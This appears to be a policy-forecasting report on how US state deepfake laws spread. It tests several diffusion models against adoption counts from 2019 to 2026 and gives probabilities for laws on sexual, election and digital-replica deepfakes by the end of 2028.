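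The EU has brought a technology law to all its members at once before. At least three members had general breach notification laws before the EU did: Germany from 2009, Austria from 2010 and the Netherlands from 2016. On May 25, 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in all 28 members at the time. It requires organizations to report most breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, and to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which follow many EU rules, joined that July, bringing the total to 31 countries.

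The US states took sixteen years to pass breach notification laws, counting from California's law to the last two in the spring of 2018. The EU's rule took six years from the Commission's proposal in 2012, most of them spent on negotiation. An EU rule takes effect in every member state at once, but if the years since the proposal are counted, a rush of state laws like the one after the ChoicePoint breach may reach more people sooner.

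*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes two ways EU rules spread to other countries. In the de facto effect, companies follow EU rules elsewhere because one global standard is simpler. In the de jure effect, foreign governments pass similar laws. The study found that the GDPR had led to such laws in more than five countries within about four years. It attributes most of this to the appeal of the EU's model, which foreign governments had been copying since a European convention of 1981 and an EU directive of 1995.

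The study is useful evidence of copying between countries but a poor measure of its speed. It covers data protection laws as a whole, without separating out breach notification, and "more than five" is only a lower bound. It gives no rate for countries comparable to DellaVigna and Kim's 5 percent a year, and a forecaster should not apply their figure to countries.

### Which American evidence travels

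Scandals seem to prompt deepfake laws in other countries too. South Korea's 2024 law followed the Telegram revelations by about a month, faster than almost any American state responded to a comparable event. Other legal systems can also address deepfakes by amending old statutes, and the Dutch court applied existing law without an amendment.

The evidence on party control applies poorly to Europe, where many countries have coalition governments rather than trifectas. An EU directive also binds member states whichever parties win the next election, so party control does not limit its reach as it limited the spread of age-verification laws among US states. Disagreement between parties and countries affects the negotiation instead, and can weaken the text, as with the directive's requirement that the conduct be likely to cause serious harm.

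American courts' rulings on election deepfakes are also a poor guide to how European courts will rule. European law protects political speech too, but it lets governments restrict speech to protect other people's rights if the restriction is proportionate. An American state that required labels on all deepfakes year-round would have to justify the requirement under the First Amendment, probably under strict scrutiny.

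Federal and EU law also affect a wave differently. CAN-SPAM ended the wave of American state spam laws by displacing them. The EU directive forces reluctant countries to legislate and lets others go further, so it raises the number of adopters without making their laws uniform. It also makes early counts less useful for forecasting. In 2020, when two of the 50 American states had a law on sexual deepfakes, the outcome was very uncertain. A low European count in December 2026, by contrast, is quite compatible with more than 20 countries having such a law by the end of 2028.

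## Forecasts from past waves tested against the deepfake record

Most adoptions of deepfake laws have already happened, so forecasts can be checked against the record. In July 2026 Ryan counted 48 states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes and 33 with election deepfake laws. In the test below, a hypothetical forecaster tries to predict those totals at the end of 2019, at the end of 2022 and in January 2025, using only the adoption counts available at each date. At the end of 2019, two states had sexual deepfake laws and two had election deepfake laws. Three years later, six states had sexual deepfake laws and still only two had election deepfake laws. By January 2025 the totals were 32 and 21.

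### Four ways to forecast

The simplest method assumes that every state without a law has a 5 percent chance of adopting one each year. DellaVigna and Kim published that average in 2025, but Boehmke and Skinner had already put the rate at 4.6 percent in 2012.

A second method assumes that deepfake laws spread as breach notification laws did, counting from the first law of each kind. It matches 2020 to 2003 and applies the share of remaining states that adopted a law in each year of the earlier wave: 0, 0, 45, 41, 31, 45 and 17 percent. The dates of that wave are slightly uncertain. Hamilton (2025) counts seven adoptions from 2009 to 2018, while the dates used here give six, but moving one state from 2008 to 2009 would not change any forecast below.

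Replaying the intimate-image wave from its take-off in 2014 gives shares of 26, 34, 35, 20, 33 and 50 percent. This method needs a take-off date, which nobody knows in advance. The forecasts made in 2019 and 2022 assume take-off the following year, and the one made in January 2025 assumes take-off in 2024. At the end of 2019, only six years of data since take-off existed for the intimate-image wave, so the forecast for the seventh year repeats the sixth.

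The last method fits Gray's S-curve to the counts so far, with a ceiling of 50. It estimates b by dividing all adoptions to date by all the pairs of adopters and non-adopters. For sexual deepfakes at the end of 2022, b is 4 adoptions divided by 417 pairs, or about 0.0096.

The 5 percent forecast assumes that each year 5 percent of the states without a law pass one. At the end of 2019, 48 states had no law. After seven years, 48 × 0.95⁷ = 33.52 would remain, which leaves 16.48 states with a law. Counting 2026 as a full year is reasonable because most legislatures had adjourned by July. The forecast is 17 if it starts from three states, since California, Texas and Virginia had all passed some deepfake law. The actual totals were 48 and 33.

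The table gives each method's forecast for July 2026, with its error in brackets.

| Forecast made | Kind of law | 5% a year | Breach curve | Intimate-image curve | Fitted S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Sexual | 16 (−32) | 45 (−3) | 46 (−2) | none |
| End of 2019 | Election | 16 (−17) | 45 (+12) | 46 (+13) | none |
| End of 2022 | Sexual | 14 (−34) | 42 (−6) | 39 (−9) | 22 (−26) |
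| End of 2022 | Election | 11 (−22) | 41 (+8) | 38 (+5) | 2 (−31) |
| January 2025 | Sexual | 34 (−14) | 42 (−6) | 42 (−6) | 50 (+2) |
| January 2025 | Election | 24 (−9) | 37 (+4) | 38 (+5) | 50 (+17) |
| Average error, ignoring sign | | 21 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 19 |

The timing errors follow the same pattern. Sexual deepfake laws reached a 25th state in 2024, and election deepfake laws did so in 2025.

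| Forecast made | Kind of law | 5% a year | Breach curve | Intimate-image curve | Fitted S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Sexual | 2032 (8 years late) | 2023 (1 early) | 2021 (3 early) | none |
| End of 2019 | Election | 2032 (7 late) | 2023 (2 early) | 2021 (4 early) | none |
| End of 2022 | Sexual | 2033 (9 late) | 2024 (exact) | 2024 (exact) | 2027 (3 late) |
| End of 2022 | Election | 2035 (10 late) | 2024 (1 early) | 2024 (1 early) | never |
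| January 2025 | Election | 2027 (2 late) | 2025 (exact) | 2025 (exact) | 2025 (exact) |

### What went wrong with each method

The 5 percent forecast was too low every time. Chance would move the 2019 forecast by about three states in either direction, but it missed by 17 and 32. Knowing the true average rate would have helped less than one might expect, because adoptions came in a rush that a constant rate cannot produce. The true average of 19 percent a year for sexual deepfake laws gives only 39 states by 2026, and the true average of 11 percent for election laws gives 28.

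The two replayed waves gave much better forecasts, but partly because of hindsight. Both reached all 50 states, and a forecaster in 2019 could not have known that deepfake laws would spread like them rather than like spam laws. A fair forecast at that date would have used all three waves. Seven years after their first laws, breach notification had 45 states, spam had 36 and intimate images had two. The median, 36, misses the sexual deepfake total by 12 states and the election total by three. The range of 2 to 45 reflects the uncertainty better than any single number in the table.

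The intimate-image method also depends heavily on the assumed take-off date. That wave took off ten years after New Jersey's law. A forecaster who assumed the same delay for deepfake laws would have put take-off in 2029 and predicted about two states in 2026.

No method based only on state counts could have forecast both kinds of law well in 2019. Each kind had passed in two states, so both got the same forecast. The outcomes differed by 15 states, so the two errors had to add up to at least 15.

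The fitted S-curve gave extreme forecasts in both directions. No states passed new election laws from 2020 to 2022, so b was zero and the forecast stayed at two states indefinitely. By January 2025, the many laws passed in 2024 had raised b so much that the formula gave 12.5 new election laws in 2026, though only ten states remained without one, so the table caps the total at 50. The curve is also sensitive to small differences in the data. MultiState's narrower list of sexual deepfake laws has four states at the end of 2022 instead of six, and with those counts the forecast for 2026 falls from 22 states to nine.

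### The hazards that states actually showed

Ballotpedia reported counts in January and July 2025, and Ryan's newsletter gives the next counts, so the hazard in each interval can be calculated by division.

| Period | Sexual deepfake laws | Election deepfake laws |
|---|---|---|
| January to July 2025 | 13 of 18 remaining states (72%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| July 2025 to July 2026 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 22 (23%) |

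The earlier period covers only half a year, but that half contains most of the legislative calendar. Both rates for sexual deepfakes are more than ten times the 5 percent average, and both rates for election deepfakes are nearly five times that average. However, the rate of three out of five comes from a tiny sample and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

For 2025, the S-curve was the most accurate method for sexual deepfake laws and the least accurate for election deepfake laws. It implied that 84 percent of the remaining states would adopt sexual deepfake laws, close to the 78 percent that did over the full year, and that 66 percent would adopt election deepfake laws, when 24 percent did. The breach curve implied 45 percent, and the intimate-image curve 34 percent.

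Copying between states should have raised the hazard of adopting an election deepfake law as adopters accumulated, but the hazard fell after 2024. There was one adoption for every 14 pairs in 2024, one for every 87 in 2025 and one for every 123 in the first half of 2026. The 2024 rush may have come from outside pressure that has since faded, or the number of adopters may be approaching a ceiling well below 50 states. These explanations lead to different forecasts, and the counts so far fit both.

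### Why an unfinished wave cannot fix its own ceiling

Two states had sexual deepfake laws at the end of 2019. The year-end count was still two in 2020, then rose to five in 2021, six in 2022 and 12 in 2023. The table shows two fits of Gray's formula to those five counts, one with a ceiling of 25 states and one with a ceiling of 50. Each fitted value is calculated from the previous year's actual count, while each forecast after the first is calculated from the one before it.

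| | Ceiling of 25 | Ceiling of 50 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated b | 0.0327 | 0.0147 | |
| Fitted, 2020 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Fitted, 2021 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Fitted, 2022 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 6 |
| Fitted, 2023 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 12 |
| Forecast, 2024 | 17 | 19 | 32 |
| Forecast, 2025 | 22 | 27 | 46 |
| Forecast, 2026 | 24 | 36 | 48 |

The two fits are almost identical through 2023, and their forecasts for 2024 differ by only two states, but by 2026 they are 12 apart. In the term b · A · (L − A), L − A is nearly L while A is small, so early growth depends on the product b · L, which is 0.82 in one fit and 0.73 in the other. A low ceiling with strong contagion therefore looks the same as a high ceiling with weak contagion until the curve starts to bend, and by then much of the wave is over.

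A forecaster can still use an S-curve to predict next year's count, but estimating the ceiling requires other evidence, such as the party pattern that indicated the limit on age-verification laws.

### Letting some states never adopt

Cure models estimate the ceiling from the data by splitting the states into those that could adopt and those that never will. In the simplest version, the share of states still without a law after t years is

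S(t) = (1 − π) + π · (1 − h)ᵗ

π is the share of states open to the law, and h is their yearly hazard of adopting it. The first term is constant, so the curve levels off above zero. In fuller versions, π and h depend on each state's politics and neighbors.

With only two years of data, the model can be solved by hand. If h is constant, the number of new adoptions shrinks each year by the factor 1 − h. Election deepfake laws gained seven states in 2025 and five in the first half of 2026, so 1 − h is 5/7 and h is about 29 percent. The number of open states in January 2025 was then 7 ÷ 0.29, or about 24.5. Adding the 21 states that already had a law gives a ceiling of about 45.

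One law more or less changes that answer greatly. If four states had acted in 2026, the ceiling would be 37. If six had, it would be 70, which is impossible with only 50 states. Vermont's bill had passed both chambers by June 2025 but became law in March 2026. If it had been signed in 2025, the count would have been eight laws that year and four in 2026, and the ceiling would again be 37.

For sexual deepfakes, the same arithmetic, with 14 adoptions in 2025 and two in 2026, gives a ceiling of 48.3 states. This implies that Ohio and New Mexico will almost certainly never act, yet the Ohio Senate has passed a bill. A model in which every state eventually adopts a law, with a hazard of about 73 percent, would also leave one or two states without a law at this point, so the counts aren't enough to tell which model is right.

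### Which adjustments would have helped

A forecaster might adjust the starting forecast for four features of a new law.

Almost every state could cover sexual deepfakes by changing a definition in an existing statute, while election deepfakes usually needed a new act. This is consistent with 48 states having laws on sexual deepfakes and 33 having laws on election deepfakes. But having a statute to amend does not help predict which states come last. Massachusetts, Mississippi, South Carolina and Wyoming had no intimate-image law at the end of 2019, and all four now have a law on sexual deepfakes. Ohio and New Mexico both had statutes to amend, and neither has done so.

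**Constitutional risk.** A forecaster in 2019 could have known that courts protect speech about candidates more strongly than fake pornography, and could therefore have halved every yearly share in the two replayed waves for election laws only. This would have changed the breach curve's errors from +12, +8 and +4 states to −1, −6 and −4, and the intimate-image curve's from +13, +5 and +5 to +1, −9 and −3. The average error would have fallen from about eight states to four. But the factor of one half was chosen with the outcomes already known. The adjustment also made one of the six forecasts worse, and applying it to age-verification laws, which carried a similar risk, would have been a mistake.

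**Partisanship.** The forecasts needed no adjustment for partisanship. Both kinds of deepfake law had early adopters from both parties, so the test that showed a partisan limit on the spread of age verification laws would have shown none here. Later party differences were small. In January 2025, 29 states had no election deepfake law, and Republicans fully controlled 15 of them. By July 2026, five of those 15 had one, compared with seven of the other 14. Chance could easily produce a gap that size.

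Adjusting for a trigger event improved the forecasts more than any other adjustment. Fake images of Taylor Swift and a robocall in President Biden's voice both appeared in January 2024. A forecaster who treated them like the 2005 ChoicePoint data breach would have applied the breach-law wave's shares from 2005 onward to the counts at the end of 2023. That gives 41 states with sexual deepfake laws and 40 with election deepfake laws by 2026, which are seven too few and seven too many. Keeping the rate at 5 percent a year gives 17 and 11, which are 31 and 22 too few. But a forecaster could have made the adjustment only after the events, and their effect cannot be separated from that of cheap image generators, whose spread had already raised adoptions in 2023.

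Trigger events also don't always lead to laws. New Mexico had two in January 2026. The Grok scandal was in the national news, and authorities arrested an Albuquerque man accused of using commercial AI tools to make thousands of sexual images of children. According to the Albuquerque Journal (2026), Attorney General Raúl Torrez and Representative Linda Serrato planned a bill with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation for companies that failed to meet technical standards. The legislative session ended in February with no law on sexual deepfakes.

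It would be tempting to combine the four features into a formula, with a weight for each. The waves covered so far do not contain enough information for that:

| Wave | Old statute to amend | First Amendment risk | Limited by party | Trigger event | Yearly rate since first law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification | No | No | No | Yes | 20% |
| Intimate images | No | Yes | No | No | 8% |
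| Spam | No | No | No | No | 16% |
| Consumer privacy | No | No | No | No | 7% |
| Age verification | No | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Some | No | Yes | 19% |
| Election deepfakes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |

The table supports a direction for some adjustments but not a size. Estimating the sizes would mean fitting five unknowns, four weights and a starting rate, to seven waves. Only one wave had an old statute to amend and only one hit a party limit, so the effects of those two factors can't be separated from whatever else was unusual about those waves. Spam and privacy have identical entries, yet one spread more than twice as fast as the other. Some of the entries are also judgment calls.

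### Published predictions

Few people have published forecasts of deepfake laws that anyone can score. The usual way to score a probability is with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). It requires a yes-or-no event, a date and a probability. Most published outlooks lack at least two of these.

Pluribus News came closest in spring 2025, when it reported that 23 states had election deepfake laws, that North Dakota had given a bill final approval, and that bills were advancing in Maryland, Montana and Vermont. North Dakota and Montana enacted laws that spring, and Vermont and Maryland did so in 2026. Naming North Dakota was hardly a forecast. For the other three, the comparison is a random pick of three from the 26 remaining states, all of which would have enacted laws by July 2026 only about one time in 30. The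 article missed Nevada, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island, which all acted in 2025. It also left out Georgia, where a bill had passed both chambers in March and then died.

A bill moving through the current session is therefore useful evidence that a state will enact a law, but a bill that came close in an earlier session is not. In Public Citizen's tracker of election deepfake bills, 29 states had no law in January 2025. In 15 of them, a bill had passed at least one chamber in 2024, and five of those 15 (33 percent) had a law by July 2026. Among the other states whose legislatures met in 2024, four of 11 (36 percent) had one by then.

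In its outlook for 2026, MultiState predicted that lawmakers would go beyond people who make and share deepfakes and target AI platforms, payment processors, hosting services and cloud providers. It added that states could also push for watermarks and other proof of where content came from. The prediction about platforms came true with Minnesota's ban on undressing services in May, though that law does not cover payment processors. The platform prediction was fairly safe, since Public Citizen's tracker of intimate deepfake bills already listed platform laws in California and Florida in October 2025, and Minnesota had a platform bill pending. Ohio's watermark bill passed one chamber, which fits the prediction that states could push for watermarks but would fall short of a prediction that a state would pass such a law. MultiState got the direction right but gave no probabilities to score.

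CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, which uses a tracker of state AI bills as of April 2026, lists platform liability as an issue to watch and names New York, California and New Jersey, but the most notable new law came from Minnesota. CAID also expected state activity to continue whatever Congress did, and it has. States had enacted 58 deepfake laws by late July 2026, compared with 64 by the same point in 2025. But CAID's data are a poor basis for a forecast. Its keyword search found no deepfake bills in Indiana, Maine or Michigan, though all three have deepfake laws. The paper also describes the DEFIANCE Act as law since 2024, though the House had yet to vote on that bill in February 2026.

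### Probabilities for the end of 2028

These forecasts date from December 5, 2026, and concern laws enacted by December 31, 2028. A law counts even if a court later blocks it.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ohio enacts a law on sexually explicit deepfakes | 70% |
| New Mexico does | 60% |
| All 50 states have such a law | 42% |
| At least 35 states have enacted an election deepfake law | 90% |
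| At least 38 | 60% |
| At least 40 | 30% |
| At least 45 | 2% |
| At least 12 states have enacted a digital replica law | 70% |
| At least 15 | 30% |
| At least 25 | 5% |
| Congress enacts a law that displaces later state replica laws | 20% |

Holdouts act more slowly than other states. The last four or five states in each of the breach, intimate-image and sexual deepfake waves had 51 yearly chances in total to adopt a law and did so 11 times, a rate of 22 percent. At that rate, each of the two states still without a sexual deepfake law has a 39 percent chance of adopting one within two years. In 2026, two of the last four states acted, and at that rate the chance is 75 percent. Estimates for both remaining states should be toward the upper end of that range, because the law is popular and legislators in both have written bills.

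Ohio's bill has cosponsors from both parties, according to its Ohio House page. News From The States reports that the attorney general, local prosecutors and the Ohio Domestic Violence Network support the bill. Trau does not expect AI rules to pass by the December deadline, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in January. Ingles (2026) reports in *Republicans in Ohio Senate send controversial abortion-related bills to DeWine* that Republican senators have been using the last weeks of the session for other priorities. They want to finish before a Democratic governor takes over. Divided government should not hurt the bill much, since states with divided governments have passed many deepfake laws. Separating the ban on child abuse material from the disputed right to sue would help more.

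New Mexico's chance of passing a law is lower, at 60 percent, because its 2027 session is the only full-length one before 2029 and a new governor could keep a deepfake bill off the agenda in 2028. Multiplying that by the other state's 70 percent gives a 42 percent chance that every state has a law. The chance that neither state passes one is 12 percent.

**Election deepfakes.** Across 2025 and the first half of 2026, states without an election deepfake law had 51 yearly chances to pass one and took 12 of them, or 24 percent. Two more sessions at that rate would add seven states to the 33 that already have laws. That is probably too many, because the states most willing to act tend to go first, and the adoption rate for breach laws fell by more than half near the end of that wave. The estimated chance of passing a law in those two sessions is 50 percent for Illinois and Virginia, 40 percent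 for Connecticut and New Jersey, and 25 percent for each of the other 13 states. Together, these estimates imply five new states, for a total of about 38.

Virginia's legislature passed deepfake bills in 2025, but the Republican governor vetoed them. A Democrat now holds the office, though Public Citizen's tracker shows no new bill there in 2026. Illinois Democrats folded their deepfake bills into a larger elections bill in May. That bill was not one of the two election bills that passed before the session ended, according to Ballotpedia's *Illinois lawmakers require school districts to provide voter registration opportunities* (2026). Connecticut and New Jersey are also under Democratic control, and states under Democratic control have adopted deepfake laws slightly faster. Bills in Iowa and Missouri passed one chamber in 2026, but this does not raise those states' odds in the forecast,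 because near misses in 2024 did not predict adoption.

If the 17 states acted independently, the total would usually fall within two states of 38. The table gives a wider range because an appeals court ruling on California's law or a scandal in the 2028 presidential campaign would affect many states at once.

Nine states have digital replica laws, two calendar years after Tennessee's. The adoption rate since then has been 5 or 6 percent a year, and two more years at that rate would give 13 states. As a check, the seven earlier waves had reached 2, 5, 5, 12, about 20, 27 and 34 states four calendar years after the first law, for a median of 12. The two methods give similar central estimates, but three of the seven waves had reached about 20 or more states by then, so 15 or more is a real possibility.

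A federal law could end the wave early. The estimated chance of one is 20 percent because the current bill has cleared a Senate committee but met resistance on the floor, and it will have to start over in January 2027. Even if it passed in 2028, several more states would probably have acted first. Reaching 25 states, which has an estimated 5 percent chance, would require something like the 2024 rush, and so far no scandal over a cloned voice has caused one.
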